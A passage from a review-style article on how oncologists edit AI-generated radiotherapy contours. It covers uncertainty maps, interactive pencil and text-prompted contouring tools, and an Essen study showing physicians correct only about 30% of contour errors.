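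D's results are the hardest to explain. D was the only one who did not find the map helpful, yet D's ratings changed the most. With the map, D felt less sure of the prostate contours but edited them less and finished sooner. The colours may have made D doubt parts of the contours without showing where they should go instead.

Two contours show how strongly a map might influence an oncologist. Without the map, B heavily edited the auto-contour of one patient's prostate, and the result had a Dice score of 0.91 against the original. With the map, B left the auto-contour almost unchanged, and the score rose to 0.98. For another patient, the map showed a large uncertain region beside the rectum that the auto-contour partly included. E left this region out in the first round but included it in the second, which increased the contoured volume of the rectum by more than a quarter. The study cannot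 establish which version was right in either case.

### Were the missing edits needed?

An edit in a blue area means an oncologist disagreed with all ten versions of the network. Half of this disagreement disappeared in the second round. Whether that was good for patients depends on whether the oncologists or the network had been right, and nobody measured this.

Rogowski and colleagues think the map made the oncologists trust the software more where its uncertainty was low. They consider this mostly beneficial because it saved time and could reduce differences between oncologists. But they say the training contours must match the department's own practice, as they did in Lund. Otherwise, relying on the map could make staff overconfident in areas the software has labelled wrongly.

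Some evidence supports this reading. The auto-contours were already good, so there was little to correct. The prostate volumes did not change significantly between rounds (*p* = 0.89), which suggests the abandoned edits had not consistently added or removed tissue. Volumes also varied less between oncologists. Much of the first round's editing may therefore have reflected personal preference, the kind of tidying the Royal College of Radiologists tells British staff not to spend time on.

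The same results also fit automation bias. The oncologists may have looked less closely at blue areas, although blue meant only that ten very similar networks agreed. E's figures fit this explanation worryingly well. In the first round, E moved about 9% of the prostate surface by more than a millimetre in a typical patient. In the second, E moved about 1%, finished a third sooner and felt more confident. The drop means either that E's extra corrections in the first round were unnecessary or that E left out necessary ones in the second.

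Rogowski and colleagues acknowledge that automation bias could have contributed. In written comments, the oncologists raised the related concern that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to make necessary edits outside the coloured region.

Counting changed voxels isn't enough, because the count doesn't show how far the line moved. An oncologist can edit a blue area, where the ten versions agree closely, by moving the line a single voxel or by adding a centimetre of tissue that all ten versions missed. A voxel in these scans is less than a millimetre wide within a slice, and a one-voxel change was negligible under the instructions.

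The researchers did not insert errors and count how many the oncologists corrected, and they had no independent reference contour. They measured all edits against the auto-contour itself, so an oncologist who left a wrong contour untouched would have received a perfect score. Comparing both rounds with the contours the hospital had used to treat the 35 patients would have been a start, though hardly an independent check, because the networks were trained on contours from the same department.

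The map also always came in the second round. By then the oncologists had edited 70 contours from the same software and had perhaps learned that it was usually right. The researchers did not test how much an oncologist's contours change between two rounds without a map, so practice alone could explain some or all of the difference. Practice could most easily explain the time saved. It seems a less natural explanation for why the change was concentrated in blue areas, though a general decline in editing might produce that pattern if most of the marginal edits had been there.

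### When fewer edits would do harm

Whether the map helps depends on where the errors lie. Suppose, using rates invented for illustration, that oncologists find 60% of errors without a map, and that the map raises this to 80% in coloured areas but lowers it to 30% in blue ones. If 80 out of 100 errors lie in coloured areas, the oncologists find 64 + 6 = 70 with the map, compared with 60 without it. If only 40 do, they find 32 + 18 = 50, which is fewer than without the map. At these rates, the map helps only if more than 60% of the errors lie in coloured areas, where the networks disagree.

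In *Is Monte Carlo uncertainty a good predictor of manual adjustments*, Ionescu, Looney and colleagues studied how well uncertainty matches error by looking at where clinicians edit. Such edits can be a fair test of an uncertainty map if the clinicians have not seen it. But the Lund results suggest that once a hospital displays the map, staff may edit less in blue areas whether or not the contours there are right. The remaining edits would then match the map better, and the map would appear more accurate even though it had not changed.

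Simulations avoid this problem by leaving the clinician out. One in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026) used scans of ten prostate cancer patients and replaced every voxel above a chosen uncertainty threshold with its label in the reference contour. This imitates an editor who corrects everything in the coloured area perfectly and changes nothing else. It can show how much correcting that area could improve the contour, but not whether real clinicians would achieve that improvement or what they would miss elsewhere.

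Some developers want the map to direct the clinician's work more firmly. *Uncertainty-Guided Handshake* (2026), on brain tumours, criticises most uncertainty maps as passive overlays and proposes using uncertainty to narrow the clinician's search to a tight band around the boundary. This should save a good deal of time if the errors are in the band. But an error that the networks made with low uncertainty might lie outside it, and the clinician would then have even less reason to look there than the oncologists in Lund had.

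### A second study, with less encouraging results

Several researchers from the Lund study also worked on a later study of rectal cancer. In *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation*, Maruccio, Simões and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to edit CTV contours for ten patients in two sessions, with and without uncertainty maps. The researchers simulated the contours and maps from a dataset in which several observers had contoured the same patients, rather than generating them with a network.

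The clinicians took about as long and edited about as much with the maps as without them. Both measures fell significantly in the second session, which Maruccio and colleagues attribute to learning from repeating the task. In Lund, the oncologists always had the map in the second round, so a similar learning effect would have looked like a benefit of the map. This makes it much harder to credit the map with the 14% to 33% time savings.

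The later study does not fully refute the Lund findings. With six clinicians and ten patients, it could have missed a modest effect, and a rectal CTV includes tissue whose boundaries are harder to see than the edge of the prostate. Total editing also does not show whether clinicians shifted their attention between parts of a contour, which was the most striking result in Lund.

In interviews, the clinicians indicated that workload, mood, memory and anchoring on the contour in front of them shaped their decisions more than the maps did. They had little trust in the maps and used them mainly to confirm what they already thought. This habit would limit both the harm from a misleading map and the benefit of a good one. Maruccio and colleagues conclude that uncertainty maps may be of limited value when the contours are already good. Both studies used good contours, so neither tested the maps on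 poor ones, where reviewers need the most help.

Neither study counted how many known errors clinicians found, and such a count is difficult with an uncertainty map. If a researcher creates an error by moving part of a finished contour, the map still shows its coloured band along the original edge. Clinicians could spot the error from the mismatch, which would make the map seem more helpful than it is. To produce a confident error, the researcher would have to build it into the networks, for example by retraining all ten versions on contours that leave out the lowest 5 millimetres of the prostate. The map would then be blue over the missing tissue, as in a real failure of this kind. Rogowski and colleagues have released the Lund scans, contours and maps as an open dataset, so another department could try this without collecting new patient data.

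### What clinicians in four hospitals asked for

The continuous rainbow display in Lund is only one way to show uncertainty. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues asked clinicians in three Dutch hospitals and one in Brussels what they would prefer. All four hospitals already used contouring networks, but most of the participants had never heard that a network's uncertainty could be estimated. Once the researchers had explained this, all the participants agreed that such estimates would help them.

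In a second session, the researchers presented ten designs. Participants scored each from 0 to 5 for overall value, ease of use, training needs and expected time savings. The overall averages for the four best and three worst designs are below.

| Design | Average overall score |
|---|---|
| Contour in two colours, green where the model is confident and red where it is not | 3.87 |
| One green or red light for the whole organ | 3.23 |
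| Contour coloured on a continuous scale | 3.20 |
| Continuous map of the region around the edge | 3.11 |
| Green or red light for each slice, with lines showing the dose | 1.79 |
| Percentage for each slice | 1.77 |
| Percentage for the whole organ | 1.73 |

The map used in Lund most resembles the continuous map, which came fourth. Many participants said they had a "binary mind". They worried that two people would react differently to a figure such as 70% unless everybody agreed on a threshold above which to trust the software, in which case two colours would be enough. Several groups favoured showing a light for the whole organ first, and details only if that light is red. Separate research has already produced software that warns about a whole contour in this way.

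Participants disagreed about adding dose to the display. Some thought it would be too much information. Others wanted to use it to hide uncertainty that did not matter, so that a doubtful edge in a low-dose area could stay green. This would direct attention to errors that affect the patient, which neither the Dice score nor the Lund map does.

The number of participants is unclear. The text gives 16 (ten oncologists and six radiation therapists), but a table of their experience lists 19 (ten oncologists and nine therapists). The published averages fit neither figure well. For example, an average of 3.20 is impossible if 16 or 19 people each give a whole or half point, but possible with 15. Perhaps some therapists joined the discussion without completing a score sheet. The uncertainty hardly affects the ranking at the top and bottom, but it is another reason not to read much into the small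 gaps between second, third and fourth place. Some participants also discussed the designs while scoring them.

These scores are based on pictures and descriptions, since nobody used the designs to edit a contour. If clinicians in Lund did edit less because an area was blue, a green line might discourage editing even more, because green suggests that somebody has already approved that part. A coloured line also shows uncertainty only where the software has drawn a contour. The uncertain region that E added to the rectum lay partly outside the auto-contour. A map of the surroundings could show the whole region, but a two-colour contour would at most have turned red along the side facing it.

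### A slider instead of a single line

Researchers at the University Medical Center Groningen, one of the four hospitals, built an interface that shows the probabilities themselves. *Designing a User Interface for Semi-Automatic Tumor Segmentation*, a master's thesis by Ziegfeld (2022), presents the design, which is for outlining throat tumours on combined PET and CT scans. The user moves a slider to set a probability threshold. At 90%, the contour encloses only the tissue that the network rates as at least 90% likely to be tumour, and at lower settings it grows. The oncologist picks the contour that best matches their judgment and edits it. A smaller picture shows the contours for all thresholds at once.

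Nine clinicians tried a prototype for about half an hour each. They gave it a usability score of 84.72 out of 100, compared with an average of 68 for systems rated on this scale. They agreed that the map improved their understanding of the network's predictions (5.89 out of 7) and preferred it to a single contour (5.78 out of 7).

The display might help expose errors, as one case suggests. Healthy tonsils can take up the PET tracer, and the network marked this normal uptake as a second tumour. Because all the thresholds were visible, participants could see that the real tumour had a core of high probability while the false one had only low values, so the false one did not confuse them much. Both would have looked equally certain if the display had shown only a single contour at a low threshold.

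*Probability maps for deep learning-based head and neck tumor segmentation* (De Biase, Ziegfeld and colleagues, 2024) concludes from the user study that such maps are explainable, transparent and a better alternative to a single contour. This claims too much, because a probability of 0.6 does not show what the network based it on. The map is transparent only about the network's output. As Ziegfeld's thesis acknowledges, the evaluation relied entirely on participants' self-reports. The participants were volunteers, perhaps keener on AI than their colleagues, and the study did not measure whether they contoured better or faster with the maps.

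Less experienced clinicians seemed to trust the predictions more readily. One said they could rely on the predictions when they did not know where the tumour was, which is when they would be least able to notice an error. Some participants expected never to use the low probabilities, and Ziegfeld added an option to hide them. Hiding them tidies the screen, but if the network has missed part of a tumour, a patch with a probability of 20% or 30% may be the only sign of it.

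Ziegfeld recommends that clinicians scroll through the scan and form their own idea of the tumour before they ask for the prediction. Departments could also have oncologists outline the first few patients by hand and then compare their work with the software's. Both measures take some of the time the software is supposed to save.

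## Questioning a contour with pen strokes and written prompts

The Groningen slider lets an oncologist choose among contours that the network has already computed. Other programs accept a pen stroke or a sentence as a new input and compute a new contour from it. A clinician can use these programs to question the software by changing one thing and seeing how the contour changes, which helps show what the output is sensitive to.

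### How a pen stroke reaches the network

Clinicians usually correct auto-contours with a brush, which adds or erases voxels on one slice at a time. It changes only what they paint, so a large error takes a long time to fix. Mody (2026) compared the brush with an "AI pencil" for correcting tumour contours on combined PET and CT scans in a Leiden doctoral thesis, *Automated quality assurance of deep learning contours in head-and-neck radiotherapy*. With the pencil, the user draws a short line through tissue that the contour wrongly includes, or switches the setting and draws through tumour that the contour leaves out.

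The pencil uses two small U-Nets. One draws the original contour from the CT and PET scans. The other, the refinement network, redraws it from five inputs: the CT scan, the PET scan, the current contour, the strokes marked as tumour and the strokes marked as not tumour. The refinement network works in three dimensions, so a stroke on one slice also changes the slices above and below. The redrawn contour then becomes an input for the next round.

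Mody trained the refinement network on simulated strokes, which a program placed where the original contours differed from reference contours. Training adjusted the network's weights to bring the redrawn contour closer to the reference. Every training stroke was therefore correct, and the network never learned from a mistaken one. A contour that moves as the oncologist wished is no evidence that the oncologist was right. Kombat and colleagues note the same gap in two other interactive tools for head and neck tumours, whose simulated users never made a wrong correction.

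The network that drew the original contour also never receives the strokes. An oncologist who crosses out a patch of muscle learns how the refinement network responds to the stroke, but not why the original network labelled the muscle as tumour.

### Faster corrections that depend on the tool

Four radiation oncologists with 2 to 21 years of experience and seven PhD students in medical imaging corrected the contours of six patients from a French clinic. The networks had been trained on patients from other countries. Each participant corrected every patient's contours with both tools, at least a week apart. The students could see the reference contour and tried to match it, while the oncologists used their own judgment.

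The pencil was faster in all 66 comparisons, by 5% to 78% for the students and 16% to 97% for the oncologists. The table shows the oncologists' results, with Dice scores between finished contours in the last three columns.

| Patient | Time saved with the pencil | Different oncologists, brush | Different oncologists, pencil | Same oncologist, brush against pencil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40–70% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
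| 2 | 47–73% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 16–42% | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 63–86% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 75–88% | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 68–97% | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

One oncologist finished patient 6's contour nearly 13 minutes sooner with the pencil. The pencil saved the least time, between half a minute and just over two minutes, on patient 3, whose original contour was already good.

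Mody concludes that the pencil saves time while maintaining quality, because the oncologists agreed with one another about equally well with either tool (on average, 0.89 with the brush and 0.90 with the pencil). But they could all have made the same error. Mody also measured each oncologist's progress against that oncologist's own final contour, which by definition gets a perfect score, so we cannot tell from these results which tool produced the more accurate contours.

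The last column suggests that the tool influenced the result. An oncologist's two contours of the same tumour had an average Dice score of only 0.81, so oncologists agreed less with themselves across tools than with colleagues using the same tool. Mody considers the two sets of contours similar and suggests that they may differ because the oncologists had no MRI scans, physicians' notes or endoscopy videos. But the oncologists lacked these in both sessions, which should have made them differ from one another too. It seems more likely that the brush preserved much of the original contour, while the pencil replaced it with the refinement network's version. No oncologist corrected a patient twice with the same tool, so the study cannot show how much of the difference is ordinary inconsistency.

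Varian, which sells radiotherapy equipment and software, helped to fund the research.

### How consistent the responses are

In the master's thesis *Multi-Metric Clinical Validation of an Auto-Contour Refinement Tool in Head-and-Neck Radiotherapy*, Scharn (2026) retested the pencil on the same six patients with six new participants, none of them experts. In one experiment, each participant made a single stroke on the same slice. For patient 4, whose contour included too much tissue, some participants traced the faulty edge, others struck through the whole excess area, and one marked a small patch. Whichever stroke they made, the Dice score rose from 0.73 to 0.86 or 0.87.

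For patient 3, participants marked a missing piece of tumour beside an air cavity. The network added the piece but also removed tumour that the contour had correctly included, and the Dice score fell from 0.86 to about 0.76 for all six participants. Because the error was consistent, an oncologist who repeated the stroke to check the first response would get the same bad contour.

Scharn also checked whether the contour changed far from the stroke, by comparing the contours before and after it while ignoring a band of slices on either side. A score of 1 would mean that nothing outside the band had changed. For patient 4, a single stroke changed the contour well beyond the place the participant was correcting. The scores were between 0.61 and 0.75, and they were lower with wider bands, up to the widest, which excluded 10 millimetres in each direction.

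Mody offers a likely reason. The two networks were not aligned, so the refinement network's first contour may largely be what it would have produced from the scan without a stroke. The first response then mixes the effect of the stroke with the difference between the networks. Running the refinement network once without strokes would separate the two effects, because any change after a stroke was added would be due to the stroke. Scharn found no unwanted changes in distant slices after the first few strokes.

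A brush doesn't change slices that the clinician has already checked, but an early pencil stroke can, so those slices need checking again. The students in Mody's study scrolled through more slices with the pencil than with the brush in 27 of 42 comparisons, though they still finished sooner with the pencil.

Scharn's participants also corrected whole tumours with both tools, trying to match a reference contour they could see. Among the five participants analysed, after one was excluded, the pencil produced 27% of its total improvement in the first 5% of the session, compared with 6% for the brush. The brush ended closer to the reference, however, with a mean Dice score of 0.948 against 0.930. Later pencil strokes sometimes made the contour worse, especially around dental implants and air cavities and at the ends of the tumour. Scharn concludes that clinicians will still have to correct complex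 slices by hand. The pencil seems better suited to removing a large error quickly than to correcting the last few millimetres.

### From a sentence to a contour

A pen stroke can show the network where a tumour is, but not that the patient has had surgery or that the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. Text prompts can include this information. In some systems, software takes it from the patient's records, while in others the user types a description of the target.

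A text-prompted network has a language part and an image part. The language part turns the sentence into a list of numbers, *t*. The image part, often a U-Net, computes a list of features *v* of the same length for each voxel. Training adjusts the weights so that a voxel's features match the numbers for descriptions that apply to it. In simplified form, the program scores the match by multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results:

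*z* = Σₖ *t*ₖ*v*ₖ.

It then converts the score into a probability and draws the contour as usual, keeping voxels with positive scores.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for how much the voxel looks like tumour and one for position, positive in the upper left lung and negative in the lower right. (Real lists are much longer, and their numbers seldom have such clear meanings.)

| Voxel | Features | "Tumour in the left upper lobe": (2, 3) | "Tumour in the right lower lobe": (2, −3) |
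|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, upper left | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 |
| Healthy lung, upper left | (−2, 1) | −1 | −7 |
| Healthy lung, lower right | (−2, −1) | −7 | −1 |

The program outlines the tumour when given the correct sentence. If the sentence names the wrong lobe, no voxel has a positive score and the program draws nothing, even though the tumour is plainly visible. According to Buchner and colleagues, VoxTell, a 2025 model that accepts free text, combines the sentence with the image at several stages of its decoder instead of once at the end.

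### Which words move the line

In *Exploring Prompt Alignment with Clinical Factors in Zero-Shot Segmentation VLMs*, Pai, Heintz and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts for VoxTell from patients' clinical notes, then changed the prompts to find out which details affected its contours of lung tumours.

| Prompt | Mean Dice score |
|---|---|
| "Tumor" | 0.54 |
| "Lung tumor" | 0.72 |
| Diagnosis only | 0.65 |
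| Full clinical description | 0.86 |
| Full description plus invented details | 0.86 |
| "Liver cyst" | No contour |

The stated location affected the Dice score most. Changing it alone lowered the score by more than 0.5 in 63% of tests. Changing the tumour type raised or lowered the score by that much in 2 of 96 tests, and the median change was 0.009. Changing the stage also had little effect.

For the visible tumour, this is mostly how a contouring program should behave, since correcting the stage in the notes does not move the edge of the mass. Oddly, though, when VoxTell was given only a diagnosis, it did very well with "adenocarcinoma", a common lung cancer, but drew nothing for the rare "leiomyosarcoma". The stage does matter for a target that includes lymph nodes, because it helps to decide which nodes need treatment. Pai and colleagues warn that a model driven almost entirely by location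 may be unsuitable for such targets.

The researchers also paired scans with other patients' prompts. The mean Dice score was 0.91 for matching pairs and 0.41 for mismatched ones, and nearly half of the mismatched pairs produced no contour. If those count as zero, the others must have averaged over 0.7, so a description of the wrong patient often produced a fairly good outline of the tumour, perhaps because some of the patients had tumours in similar places. The invented details also barely changed the score. An oncologist therefore cannot take a plausible contour as confirmation that the prompt was correct.

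These tests used seven patients, and the mismatched pairs came from only five. The seven patients were also easy cases. VoxTell's mean Dice score was 0.86 on these seven with full prompts, but only 0.61 on all 93 patients in the dataset. An nnU-Net trained on patients from the same source scored 0.69 on the full dataset, though the difference from VoxTell was not statistically significant.

LLMSeg, a system for contouring breast and prostate CTVs, receives the stage, the type of surgery and the side of the body as text. Buchner and colleagues report that when its developers changed the text to a more advanced nodal stage, the contour expanded to include the regional lymph drainage, as one would hope. This is a good example of questioning by interaction, because an oncologist knows roughly what the change should do and can see whether it happens. The text also helped in new hospitals. LLMSeg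 had Dice scores of 0.82 and 0.84 on two outside groups of breast patients, and its image-only counterpart did much worse on both.

Other models seem to make little use of the text. Buchner and colleagues describe an experiment on brain tumours in which correct written instructions raised the Dice score by only 0.02 to 0.05 compared with blank or contradictory ones. In a study of cell nuclei, different wordings of the same request produced different outlines. VoxTell outlined brain metastases well when Buchner's own team tried it, but it could not add a margin around them, a routine step in radiotherapy.

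A high Dice score does not rule out these weaknesses, because a network that ignores the text may still find the tumour from the image. Buchner and colleagues propose three further tests: changing a clinical fact that should alter the contour, removing the text altogether, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning. Few developers have run similar tests. Kombat and colleagues reviewed thirteen studies of prompted contouring for radiotherapy targets and found that prompts generally improved the Dice score, but only a few studies tested missing or incorrect prompts. The loss of accuracy in those few studies ranged from severe to almost none.

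### Written accounts of a finished contour

A language model can also describe a contour after another network has drawn it. Grillo's doctoral thesis, *An xAI Pipeline for MRI image segmentation for brain tumour identification* (2025), combined a U-Net, Grad-CAM heat maps and GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images and text. The program places an MRI slice, the reference segmentation, the network's prediction and the heat map in a row of four panels. GPT-4o then writes a description in response to either a simple request to describe the image or a longer prompt that explains the panels.

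Grillo scored the descriptions from 1 to 4 for relevance, accuracy, clarity, completeness and consistency. The system's interface lets doctors approve, correct or reject a segmentation, but Grillo had not yet tested it with clinicians. The reference panel is also a problem because new patients have no reference contour, and descriptions written with one in view may be more accurate than those written in the clinic.

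GPT-4o also made basic errors on plain MRI slices. When Grillo asked it to describe the image, it reported a tumour in 121 of the 1,497 slices that had none and missed the tumour in 136 of the 1,485 that had one. It recognised only 62 of 96 images made with T2, a standard MRI setting.

Better image recognition would not make the explanations faithful, because GPT-4o receives only the picture, without the weights, feature maps or gradients of the network that drew the contour. Suppose one network finds the edge of a tumour by its brightness and another finds it by its distance from a nearby cavity, and both draw the same line. If the panels look the same, GPT-4o has no basis for giving different reasons, yet an explanation that is true of one network would be false of the other. A heat map helps only if it differs between the two networks, and a heat map from the last layer may not differ.

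The explanation GPT-4o adds comes from its own training, which included a great deal of text about tumours. It can supply the reason a radiologist would probably give, but that reason would read just as well beside a contour that the network drew because of a scanner artefact. Developers could test for this by showing GPT-4o contours with deliberate errors and counting how often its output justifies them.

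Kombat and colleagues review RO-LMM, a system for contouring breast CTVs. Its language model summarises the clinical reports and writes a treatment strategy, which a segmentation network then uses as a prompt. The system's Dice score was 0.84 on internal patients and 0.76 on external ones, compared with 0.80 and 0.69 for the image-only version. Radiation oncologists evaluated the contours, but this did not test whether reading the strategy helps a doctor notice a wrong contour.

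Writing the reason first lets an oncologist test it. The text is an input to the drawing network, so the oncologist can edit a sentence, run the network again and see whether the contour changes. If the strategy mentions an advanced nodal stage and removing that mention doesn't change the contour, the stage was not the reason for it.

Buchner and colleagues imagine a longer chain in which a language model would also look up the relevant contouring guideline and write instructions from it. They warn that the model might retrieve an outdated passage or give a justification that the guideline does not support, and that fluent wording could make the contour seem more credible than it is. Separate errors might also cancel out and leave a plausible contour. They suggest tracing each statement to its source. That would show whether the guideline contains the rule, but the oncologist would still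 have to check whether the contour follows it.

### What remains unanswered, and what clinics use

Pen strokes and written prompts are most useful for finding out what would change a contour, but only for inputs that the tool lets the clinician change. They cannot show whether a metal filling caused an error in the contour, because testing that would require editing the scan. They also reveal nothing directly about the training data, although a blank response to "leiomyosarcoma" might lead a physicist to ask how many such tumours the data included. The oncologist must still judge from the scan and the patient's record whether the final contour is right.

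None of these tools appears to be in routine clinical use. In a survey of departments in German-speaking countries, 65.7% already used AI contouring software, but Buchner and colleagues find that clinics still rely mainly on atlases and networks built for fixed sets of structures. Buchner and colleagues class most prompted systems as proof-of-concept or early research. All thirteen studies that Kombat and colleagues reviewed used existing patient data, and none measured the effect on dose. Mody had to build a separate web interface for the pencil because researchers could not connect to the contouring tools in the widely used commercial programs.

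Regulation may slow adoption further. A system that looks up guidelines could follow a new edition without retraining, but under European rules a change to a certified product may require a new assessment.

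## The Essen experiment: how much of an error physicians correct

Clinicians who notice a misplaced line and correct it with a brush, an AI pencil or a written prompt start from the existing line, and they may not move it far enough. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) measured how far physicians at University Hospital Essen in Germany moved misplaced lines. On average, the physicians corrected about 30% of an error.

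### Three starting contours for the same target

The study concerned patients having online adaptive radiotherapy for bladder cancer. Staff take a cone-beam CT scan on the treatment machine before they adapt the plan, and another once the new plan is ready, because the bladder keeps filling in the meantime. Guberina and colleagues used pairs of these scans. They took the CTV from the earlier scan as correct and transferred it to the later one in three ways:

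- a contour-guided method, which deforms the earlier scan until its bladder and rectum match those on the later one;
- a hybrid method, which also matches the brightness of the two images;
- a rigid copy, which aligns the scans and transfers the CTV without changing its shape.

A neural network had outlined the bladder and rectum on the later scan but not the CTV, so "AI-based" in the study's title describes only part of the process.

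Two researchers searched 213 treatment sessions for places where the contour-guided and hybrid CTVs differed by more than 5 millimetres. They chose 13 patches of surface, each between 1 and 25 square centimetres, on scans from ten sessions. Every patch lay near a landmark, such as the pubic bone or a calcification in the prostate. The researchers aligned the two scans at that landmark and placed the original patch on the later scan, which gave them a reference independent of any edits to that scan.

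Because of how the patches were selected, the contour-guided line always ran inside the hybrid one. It was less accurate at 11 of the 13 patches. Most of the large errors therefore left out tissue that should have received the full dose.

Thirteen physicians edited the ten CTVs three times, once from each starting contour, in sessions spread over three months. They worked in random order, did not know which method had produced a contour, and had up to 100 minutes for each set of ten. The earlier scan, with its correct CTV, was open beside the one they were editing, so they only had to find the same tissue again rather than decide what the target should include.

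### What the physicians left uncorrected

In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the patch that began further from the reference also ended further from it. If the physicians had corrected every error fully, the starting contour would not have mattered, and this would have happened only about half the time. The share was similar whether the two starting contours were more than 7 millimetres apart (71 of 78) or closer together (80 of 91).

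In 119 of the 169 comparisons, the physicians moved the less accurate line further than the more accurate one, but not far enough. They had therefore not simply overlooked the errors.

To estimate how much of an error remained, Guberina and colleagues fitted the relationship

error after editing = *s* × error before editing,

where *s* is 0 for a complete correction and 1 for none. The average was 0.70. Individual physicians ranged from 0.43 to 1.03, so the best corrected 57% of the error and one corrected nothing. The study's abstract gives a narrower range, stating that physicians corrected between 16% and 50% on average, and the article does not explain the difference. The table applies both sets of figures to a line that starts 10 millimetres from the right place.

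| Estimate | Share corrected | Error left |
|---|---|---|
| Least effective physician | None | 10 mm |
| Low end of the abstract's range | 16% | 8.4 mm |
| Average in the article | 30% | 7 mm |
| High end of the abstract's range | 50% | 5 mm |
| Most effective physician | 57% | 4.3 mm |

If the missed tissue lies outside the contour, a PTV margin of 3 millimetres would not reach its far edge in any of these cases. A 5-millimetre margin would reach it only in the last two. A 7-millimetre margin would just reach it after an average correction, but would leave no room for movement or set-up error.

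Experience helped a little. Compared with physicians who had less than two years of contouring experience, those with two to four years corrected about 13 percentage points more of an error, and those with more than four years about 12 points more. Experience beyond the first two years made no visible difference, although the groups were small.

The researchers also used a statistical method to merge all 13 edited contours into a consensus, but it still retained 62% of the original error, not significantly less than the average physician's 70%. A consensus cancels out individual errors when some physicians draw too far out and others too far in, but here most of them had corrected too little, which left their errors in the same direction.

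The 169 comparisons all come from the same 13 patches, so they provide less evidence than 169 independent comparisons would. The confidence interval for the main result, 84% to 94%, was calculated as if they were independent and is probably too narrow. The estimate of *s* is more reliable because it comes from a model that accounts for repeated measurements of the same patches and physicians.

### The dose to the missed tissue

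Guberina and colleagues then estimated the dose to the tissue between the contour and the reference. They used the equivalent uniform dose (EUD), the even dose that should have the same effect on a tumour as the uneven dose it actually receives. For *n* equal pieces of tissue with doses *D*ᵢ,

EUD = ( (1/*n*) Σᵢ *D*ᵢ^*a* )^(1/*a*).

The researchers set *a* to −20, which weights the EUD heavily towards the tissue that receives the lowest dose, because tumour cells that survive in one underdosed spot can make the treatment fail. If half the tissue receives the full prescribed dose and half receives 80% of it, the average dose is 90% of the prescription but the EUD is about 83%.

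| Contour | PTV margin | Patches where the missed tissue had an EUD below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Contour-guided, unedited | 3 mm | 38% |
| Consensus of the edited contours | 3 mm | 23% |
| Consensus of the edited contours | 5 mm | 15% |
| Consensus of the edited contours | 7 mm | 8% |

These percentages correspond to five, three, two and one of the 13 patches. Editing helped, but protecting more than 90% of the patches still required a 7-millimetre margin. The results are milder than the 10-millimetre example suggests, partly because many errors were smaller and partly because the dose falls off gradually beyond the edge of the PTV.

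The harm to a patient might be small, because the missed tissue typically made up only 1.4% of the CTV and errors that fall in different places at each session will partly even out. But a bladder that fills during every session could push the error in the same direction each time.

Adaptive radiotherapy is meant to allow smaller margins than standard treatment, in which bladder margins are often more than 10 millimetres. Guberina and colleagues calculate that, if the 13 patches are typical of the whole CTV, the part of the margin that covers changes in anatomy could shrink to about 70% of its usual size. If physicians corrected the contours completely, that part could in principle disappear.

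### Why the line stays near its starting point

Guberina and colleagues attribute the result to automation bias. Anchoring could also produce it, because people who adjust a given answer tend to stop as soon as it looks acceptable, whether or not they trust its source. Similar effects occur elsewhere in medicine. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports one among radiologists reading mammograms with AI that had missed a cancer.

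Physicians may also have left errors in place without any bias, because they could not tell where the line should run and reasonably left it alone. Cone-beam scans generally show soft tissue less clearly than planning scans, though the study did not assess image quality, and a CTV includes tissue with no visible edge. To separate this explanation from anchoring, some of the physicians would have had to draw the CTV on the later scan without a starting contour, and none did. If their lines had been just as far from the reference, the images would explain the error. The error reaches the plan either way, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy, because training against bias will not help a physician see a blurred edge.

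Older work on image registration provides some evidence of anchoring. In *Validation of Varian's SmartAdapt® deformable image registration algorithm for clinical application*, oncologists edited contours that software had transferred to a new scan and also drew the same structures from scratch. In nearly all cases, the edited contours resembled the software's proposals more closely than those drawn from scratch did. However, Casati and colleagues found no significant bias when oncologists in Florence edited atlas contours, though their test could have missed a modest one.

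The 30% figure may not apply to every auto-contour, because it comes from one hospital, one kind of tumour and patches selected for large disagreements. The physicians also had about ten minutes for each CTV, and contours that a network draws directly may have errors that are easier or harder to see. Constantinou and colleagues reported that clinicians in Cambridge removed 72% to 81% of seeded errors when editing organs at risk. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the Cambridge team classed each error as removed or not, while the Essen team measured the distance that remained.

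None of the physicians in Essen received an explanation of the contours, so the study is a baseline for testing explanations. Researchers could repeat it and give half the physicians a heat map or an uncertainty map. A useful explanation would bring *s* below 0.70, and one that only made the contours more convincing would raise it. The oncologists in Lund edited less when they had an uncertainty map, but the errors in their contours were not known, so nobody could tell whether the map was useful or only made the contours more convincing.

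### Why agreement is not accuracy

A study of prostate cancer shows how a shared starting contour can make clinicians look better than they are. In *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) asked two oncologists, each with more than ten years of experience, to contour 15 patients by hand. Two months later, the oncologists edited a commercial network's contours for the same patients. They did each task twice, at least two weeks apart, and believed they were seeing 30 different patients.

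The oncologists agreed much better with each other when they used the software. The Dice score between their contours rose from 0.78 to 0.89 for the prostate, which was the CTV, and from 0.76 to 0.90 for the rectum. Each oncologist was also more consistent from one session to the next.

Arjmandi and colleagues then added ten patients and compared all the contours with a reference that three specialists had drawn together. The table gives the mean Dice scores.

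| Structure | Software alone | Oncologist 1, by hand | Oncologist 1, edited | Oncologist 2, by hand | Oncologist 2, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

For the prostate, both oncologists improved on the software but did worse than they had by hand. For the rectum, one did worse and the other about the same. For the bladder, where the software was already good, editing gave slightly better results than drawing by hand.

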